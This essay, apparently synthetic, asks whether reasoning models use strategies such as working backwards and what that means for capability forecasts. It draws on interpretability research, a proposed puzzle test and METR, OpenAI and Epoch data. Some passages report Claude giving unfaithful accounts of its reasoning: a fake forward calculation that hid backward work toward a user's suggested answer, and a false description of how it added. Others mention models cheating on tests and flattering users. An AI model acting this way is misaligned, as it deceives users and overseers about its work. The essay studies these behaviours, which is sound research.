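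### Plans that never reach the text

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a model doing something very similar. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary language model, by building a second network that approximates it with millions of features, many of which represent recognisable concepts. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked the results by strengthening or suppressing the same features in Claude itself.

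In one experiment, Claude had to write a rhyming couplet that began, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. The planned ending also affected earlier words in the second line, including "like" in "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

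Anthropic calls this powerful evidence, in its summary of the work, that models may think much further ahead than the next word. In this case, that means one line of verse ahead. But choosing an ending and then finding words that lead to it is a small example of working backwards, and the finished poem contains no sign of it.

The second experiment is closer to mathematics. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it can't calculate unaided. In the prompt, the user said they had worked it out and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4, as if it had calculated forwards. Inside the network, it had divided 4 by 5 to find what the cosine would have to be. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the suggested answer or for dividing by 5, Claude became less likely to write 0.8. When the user suggested a different answer,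 Claude arrived at that one instead.

On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude actually took the square root of 64, and a wrong suggestion didn't change its answer. The written steps were faithful only when Claude could do the calculation.

Anyone labelling the cosine trace would have recorded a forward calculation, although Claude had worked backwards from the suggested answer. So the absence version is false if it means that models never work backwards, and counts of backward steps in traces can be too low. But neither example shows a model working backwards through a problem of many steps. Claude planned a few words in one and did a single division in the other, where it used the strategy to agree with the user.

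They also don't show how common such planning is. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their examples from those successes.

Asking a model how it solved a problem is no more reliable than reading its trace. When Claude added 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate of the sum with a memorized rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. When it was asked how it got 95, its explanation was the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

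### A test that doesn't depend on the trace

Researchers can design problems so that a solver's score reveals its strategy, regardless of what the solver writes. To test for working backwards, they need pairs of equally long problems, one easy to solve from the start and the other easy to solve from the goal.

Suppose a state is a row of invented symbols, and each rule lets a solver replace one group of symbols with another. A program generates rules at random until it finds a start and a goal with a single six-move route between them. Each state reached from the start should have about eight possible next moves, and each state reached by working backward from the goal should have about two possible previous moves. Reversing every rule and swapping the start and goal gives the second problem of the pair, which has the same route in the opposite direction. The symbols are meaningless, so a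 model can't remember the answer. The problem gives rules instead of a map because a solver could check every place on a map small enough to print.

With eight options at each of six steps, a solver has 8^6 = 262,144 sequences to try from the hard end, and from the easy end only 2^6 = 64. The token budget should allow a solver to write out 64 complete sequences, or 384 moves. If a model uses 20 tokens per move, it gets 7,680 tokens plus a fixed allowance for reading the rules. These numbers give the following scores for solvers that never repeat a sequence or make a slip:

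| Solver | Easy from the goal | Easy from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Checks both ends and picks the easier one | 100% | 100% |
| Always works forwards | 0.02% | 100% |
| Always works backwards | 100% | 0.02% |
| Spends half the budget on each direction | 50% | 50% |
| Searches three moves deep from each end and looks for a match | 23% | 23% |

The forward-only solver can try 64 of the 262,144 sequences on the first problem, or one in 4,096. The last solver needs 2^3 + 8^3 = 520 sequences of three moves, but the budget allows only 128. After trying the 8 from the easy end, it can try 120 of the 512 from the hard end, or 23%.

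Real models make mistakes, but a mistake on a dead end usually doesn't change the answer, so the score depends mainly on getting the six moves of the route right. At 99% accuracy per move, the strategic solver would score about 94% on both problems, while the forward-only solver would score about 94% on one and almost nothing on the other. A hundred pairs of problems would be plenty to tell the two solvers apart.

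The budget also helps the test account for reasoning that the model doesn't write down. A model may well consider a few moves this way, as Claude did with its rhymes. But for forward-only search to remain a plausible explanation, the model would have to consider about 4,000 sequences internally for each one it wrote. The model must not have a programming tool during the test, because a short program could try all 262,144 sequences in moments.

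A model might score low on the problems that are easier from the goal because it works backwards poorly, rather than because it chooses the wrong direction. The researchers should therefore accept the route written in either order, and run every problem again with an instruction that names the easier end. A model that scores 90% with the instruction and 5% without it can work backwards but doesn't choose to, as the control version predicts. A model that scores 5% both times can't work backwards well enough for its choice to matter.

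People should take the same test, with the same limit of 384 written moves. If most of them also start at the beginning and fail, a model that does the same is no worse at strategy than they are. If they quickly notice that only two rules apply at the goal, the gap between their scores and the model's would measure the strategic skill the model lacks.

If a model scored well on both problems without a hint, that result would refute the absence version for working backwards and the control version for this one choice, without relying on the model's trace. Testing the causal version would still require a separate experiment that edits the trace.

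## What missing strategies would mean for capability forecasts

Some forecasters expect progress to slow if reasoning models mostly search, because the compute that search needs grows exponentially with the number of steps a problem requires. Others expect a jump in capability, because developers could still add the missing strategies. Many think the question hardly matters, since models keep improving on measured tasks however they do it.

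### Why search without strategy should slow progress

If a forward search has four options at each step and nothing to guide the choice, it has about 4^d sequences to try at depth d. Ten times as much computation therefore takes it only 1.7 steps deeper (4^1.7 is about 10), or 3.3 steps if it searches from both ends. The gain is the same at any depth, so a developer who multiplied computing power by ten every year would add the same few steps every year.

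The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), expects problems from the price of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and Ord used one of its charts to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. The total cost was therefore about $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, nearly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long.

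OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour on the longest tasks it could complete half the time, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Ord warns that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. If they are, the comparison with people would change, but GPT-5's costs would still rise steeply.

Ord concludes that practical use of agents will fall further and further behind what they can do when cost is no limit. He doesn't claim that agents lack strategies. Poor search would produce this pattern of costs, but so would other things, such as rereading a growing record of the work at every step.

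He also argues that reinforcement learning improves scores little for the computation it uses. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more computation while answering raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times more training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, training would need 10,000 times more computation to produce the larger gain.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam doubts forecasts of imminent superintelligence and argues that models are already falling behind them in real work. Some sceptics add that if better methods became harder to find, investors would probably spend less on computing power, which would slow progress further.

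### Guidance, checkpoints and falling prices

The calculation with four options assumes that the solver treats all four as equally promising. A trained model doesn't, because it has learned which steps tend to be useful. If this guidance narrows four options to two at each step, a million sequences are enough to reach a depth of 20 steps instead of 10. An unguided solver would need about a trillion sequences to get that deep, and so a million times more computing power. But the number of sequences still grows exponentially with depth, and guidance can rule out the right option. That risk adds up with depth, as it does for Lu and colleagues' wandering solvers.

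Checkpoints can help as much as guidance. A solver that knows the halfway state of a 20-step route can search each ten-step half separately, which means trying about 2.1 million sequences in total, even without guidance. In programming, tests often serve as checkpoints because they confirm that one part works before the next begins. This may be why models manage long programming tasks that would be infeasible according to the simple formula. Research without such tests wouldn't get the same benefit.

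Past progress doesn't fit the simple formula either. Ord estimates that over seven years models grew 4,000 times larger and ran about 100,000 times more often per task. That is roughly 400 million times as much computation, enough to add about 14 steps to an unguided forward search with four options at each step. Over the same period, models went from programming tasks that take a person a few seconds to ones that take a few hours, so they can't be searching blindly. Progress would slow in the way the argument predicts only if guidance no longer improved fast enough to keep up with harder problems.

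Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord's economic argument. It accepts that new abilities are expensive at first, but estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, and that December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell to about a third. Epoch AI also considers Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning shaky, because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis and because training methods have probably improved since.

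The drop in tokens is evidence about strategy as well as price, because cheaper chips would make a search less expensive without making it shorter. GPT-5.2 must therefore have searched more selectively or done more of the work inside the network. Some evidence suggests that newer models do more internally. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time without writing any steps. Its rough estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is 15 to 40 minutes, though this is uncertain because the model scored near the top of the test's range. The same researchers' median forecast had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. At least some progress therefore doesn't depend on longer traces.

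### Why better self-monitoring could bring a jump

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who has also worked on the neuroscience of decision-making, thinks poor metacognition explains much of the gap between how much language models know and how well they use it. Metacognitive skills include double-checking a doubtful step, searching memory for another method, and judging how much effort to spend on a question. Herd argues that researchers overlook these skills because people practise them until they become automatic, just as an expert skier can't name most of the skills that skiing takes.

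He also gives a reason to expect models to be worse at this than people. Written text contains a lot of direct evidence about grammar, less about reasoning, and less still about how the writer organised that reasoning. A model that learns from text therefore learns to manage its thinking last. Reinforcement learning may not make up the difference if it mainly selects from skills the model already has. People, by contrast, can notice a weakness in their own thinking, try something else and practise it until it becomes a habit.

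Herd's main evidence is *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), in which Kargupta and colleagues compared people thinking aloud with reasoning models working on the same problems. People spent much more of their effort thinking about how to approach the problem. As problems became less structured, the models used a narrower range of strategies, although a wider range would have worked better. They also often rechecked claims they had already verified. Kargupta and colleagues concluded that the models have useful behaviours but don't use them spontaneously.

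Herd infers from this that developers could get large gains from abilities that models already have. He points to research in which simple classifiers could predict from a model's activations whether its answer was right. An outside program could use these predictions to stop the model sooner without lowering its accuracy. In other research, reasoning models tended to repeat the same error when they criticised their own work, but a modest amount of training on good critiques greatly improved their scores on difficult mathematics. Developers also have a commercial reason to work on this, because a model that abandons a hopeless approach early uses fewer tokens.

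A small improvement in judgement could have a large effect on a long task. Suppose a project requires 20 decisions about direction, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets 90% of these decisions right completes 12% of its projects. If it learns to notice and reverse half of its bad decisions, with no change in its knowledge, it gets 95% right and completes 36%.

Evidence is mixed on whether such gains are easy to get. When Kargupta and colleagues prompted models to use the kind of thinking that worked best on a problem, the prompts sometimes improved results but worsened them almost as often, especially for weaker models. Zhang and colleagues found that the best-rated strategies beat the worst-rated ones by less than four percentage points, but their test used mathematics problems, which need far fewer decisions than a research project. A jump in capability is most plausible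 on long projects, where researchers have done the least to measure the value of better judgement.

### Gains in alignment as well as capability

Herd expects better metacognition to help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He worries more about models that produce persuasive but wrong work and agree too readily with the people they assist than about models that deliberately sabotage alignment research. A model that caught more of its own errors would be a better research assistant. It might read several hundred papers on alignment, map which arguments answer which concerns, and help researchers find out what they actually disagree about.

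He also thinks that self-monitoring could make a model's behaviour more consistent. A person who feels an urge to hit someone usually stops to reconsider. In the same way, a model might detect that cheating on a programming test conflicts with most of its training and instructions. Self-monitoring could matter more once models have lasting memories, because they could check whether a new goal fits their existing ones before storing it.

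Herd accepts that these skills would speed up dangerous capabilities and make a model with bad goals more competent at pursuing those goals. He doesn't recommend that developers work on the skills, but he thinks they are doing so anyway. He also thinks the benefits for alignment might outweigh the harm, though he doesn't claim to know that they will.

In the comments on Herd's argument, one reader objects that training often rewards a model for pleasing people, so better metacognition might improve its programming but barely change its conversation. Herd replies that companies that want to replace human work need correct answers more than flattery, though he expects training to keep rewarding both. Another reader points out that models already do impressive mathematics and science with much less self-monitoring than a person of similar ability would have. If models can get around this weakness,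 fixing it may add little, which is a serious problem for the idea of a jump in capability. Herd thinks models can't go far beyond human level without understanding themselves, but the reader answers that it matters how much self-understanding they need, which nobody knows.

Another comment suggests that metacognition should improve anyway as developers do more reinforcement learning. If so, the gain would be gradual instead of the jump Herd describes, and the measured trend may already include some of it.

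### Why the trends might continue regardless

Forecasters who extrapolate trends don't need to know how models solve problems. Their best-known measure is METR's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. Advocates of extrapolation can point out that growth continued, and seems to have sped up, as developers moved from ordinary language models to reasoning models, a large change in how models work.

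Mathematics is a more striking example. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but corrections can't explain most of a rise that large. A forecast that weak strategies would keep models from solving such problems would have been wrong.

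Time horizons have serious limits as a forecasting tool. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

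A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth in time horizon from GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) to o1 (about 40 minutes) may therefore overstate how much the models improved. But newer models have horizons of several hours, where difficulty does rise with task length, and horizon growth hasn't slowed there.

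The tasks are a bigger problem for this debate. METR designed the original ones so that a program could score the results. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that models' success on such tasks is almost no evidence of whether they could replace human workers. He notes that METR itself acknowledges that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. The benchmark may therefore leave out much of the work in which a model would have to choose its own approach and notice that it was failing.

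### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive differ widely. In April and May 2026, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute set a high bar for AGI, which had to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was October 2032 for a general AI system, which it defines differently.

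New evidence in November led some forecasters to expect much faster progress. METR had spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of this speedup to AI and saw no sign of a significant bottleneck. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

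The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded by moving its dates earlier. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the group's Eli Lifland changed his median date for an AI system that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under half.

These forecasts depend on strategy more than they first appear to. Mowshowitz reports that much of the discussion treats "research taste" as the main remaining limit, since people still have better ideas about what to try and better judgement about which results are worth pursuing. Research taste includes choosing a direction and noticing when it fails, which sceptics think reasoning models do badly. Forecasters can extrapolate benchmark scores without deciding whether models have this skill, but to predict when AI will take over research, they have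 to assume that models have it or will get it.

### Long tasks without clear instructions

Research is a good test of the rival forecasts because the tasks are long and often poorly specified, and a researcher can waste days on a bad approach. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports continued exponential growth on some tasks but weaker results where judgement matters. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

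*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports a similar result for whole research projects. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a model can carry out every technical step of a project and still fail to produce research that an expert accepts.

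OpenAI has published much larger samples from its own staff. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in data up to July 2026, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It also reports that agents rarely did high-level planning. Both findings fit the idea that models need people to steer them, but neither proves it. An intervention might mean telling the agent that its approach was hopeless, or just giving it access to a file. Researchers may do the planning themselves because they enjoy it or don't trust the agents with it.

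In a November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for agents working on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could manage at a fixed success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. This is good evidence that progress on real research has not stalled.

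The figures also fit poorly with the simplest search model, in which an agent has the same chance of going wrong in each hour. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a rate of 46% on the shorter tasks would mean 21% on the longer ones. The actual rate was 35%. The comparison is imperfect because researchers choose what to give their agents and may assign long tasks only when they expect them to go well.

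Reliability looks much worse. Naam estimates from OpenAI's data that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks. For Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Forecasts based on benchmark trends gave lengths 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's task length at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than those trends predicted. A large gap remains even after accounting for how METR measures task length. Its human testers lack the background knowledge of an expert who works on the project every day, and can take up to ten times as long.

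Naam's result and OpenAI's rising success rates are compatible. If agents went wrong at a constant rate, 46% success at three hours would imply 80% success at about 50 minutes, three times Naam's estimate. So agents must fail at many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as lacking information or misunderstanding what the researcher wants. Better monitoring might help with these failures, since an agent that noticed it was unsure could ask.

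Poor judgement can't be the only weakness, however. OpenAI's agents succeeded in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users, even though people can test such code and models are supposed to be good at work that people can test. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but that is little evidence of metacognition, because monitoring a training run is different from monitoring one's own reasoning.

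### Observations that would favour each forecast

A slowdown caused by poor search should show up first in costs. If each new generation of models needed disproportionately more computation for longer tasks, and the price of older abilities also stopped falling, Ord's worry would look well founded. Growth in time horizons should then slow too. The blog post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large part of spending on computation. METR's reports showed no such slowdown by December 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027. A slowdown would point to missing strategies only if success dropped most on problems where a better approach would save the most search.

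The best evidence for a jump in capability would be a large gain from training a model to choose and monitor its approach, without changing its size or token budget. Such a model should improve much more on loosely specified work than on ordinary programming tasks, and people should have to correct its direction less often. Given a pair of puzzles that are easy from opposite ends, it should also start each one from the easier end. If it improved only on those puzzles, it would have learned a puzzle skill, and Herd's argument would gain little support.

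Forecasters would have the strongest case for ignoring strategy if results on judgement-heavy research rose in step with benchmark scores, whether or not models also improved on tests of strategy. Researchers could check this by comparing models that have similar overall benchmark scores but differ in how well they choose between approaches. If the models that choose better were also more successful on long research projects, forecasts based on benchmark scores alone would omit a factor that affects how soon AI can do research without human direction. Otherwise, forecasters could safely leave strategy out.
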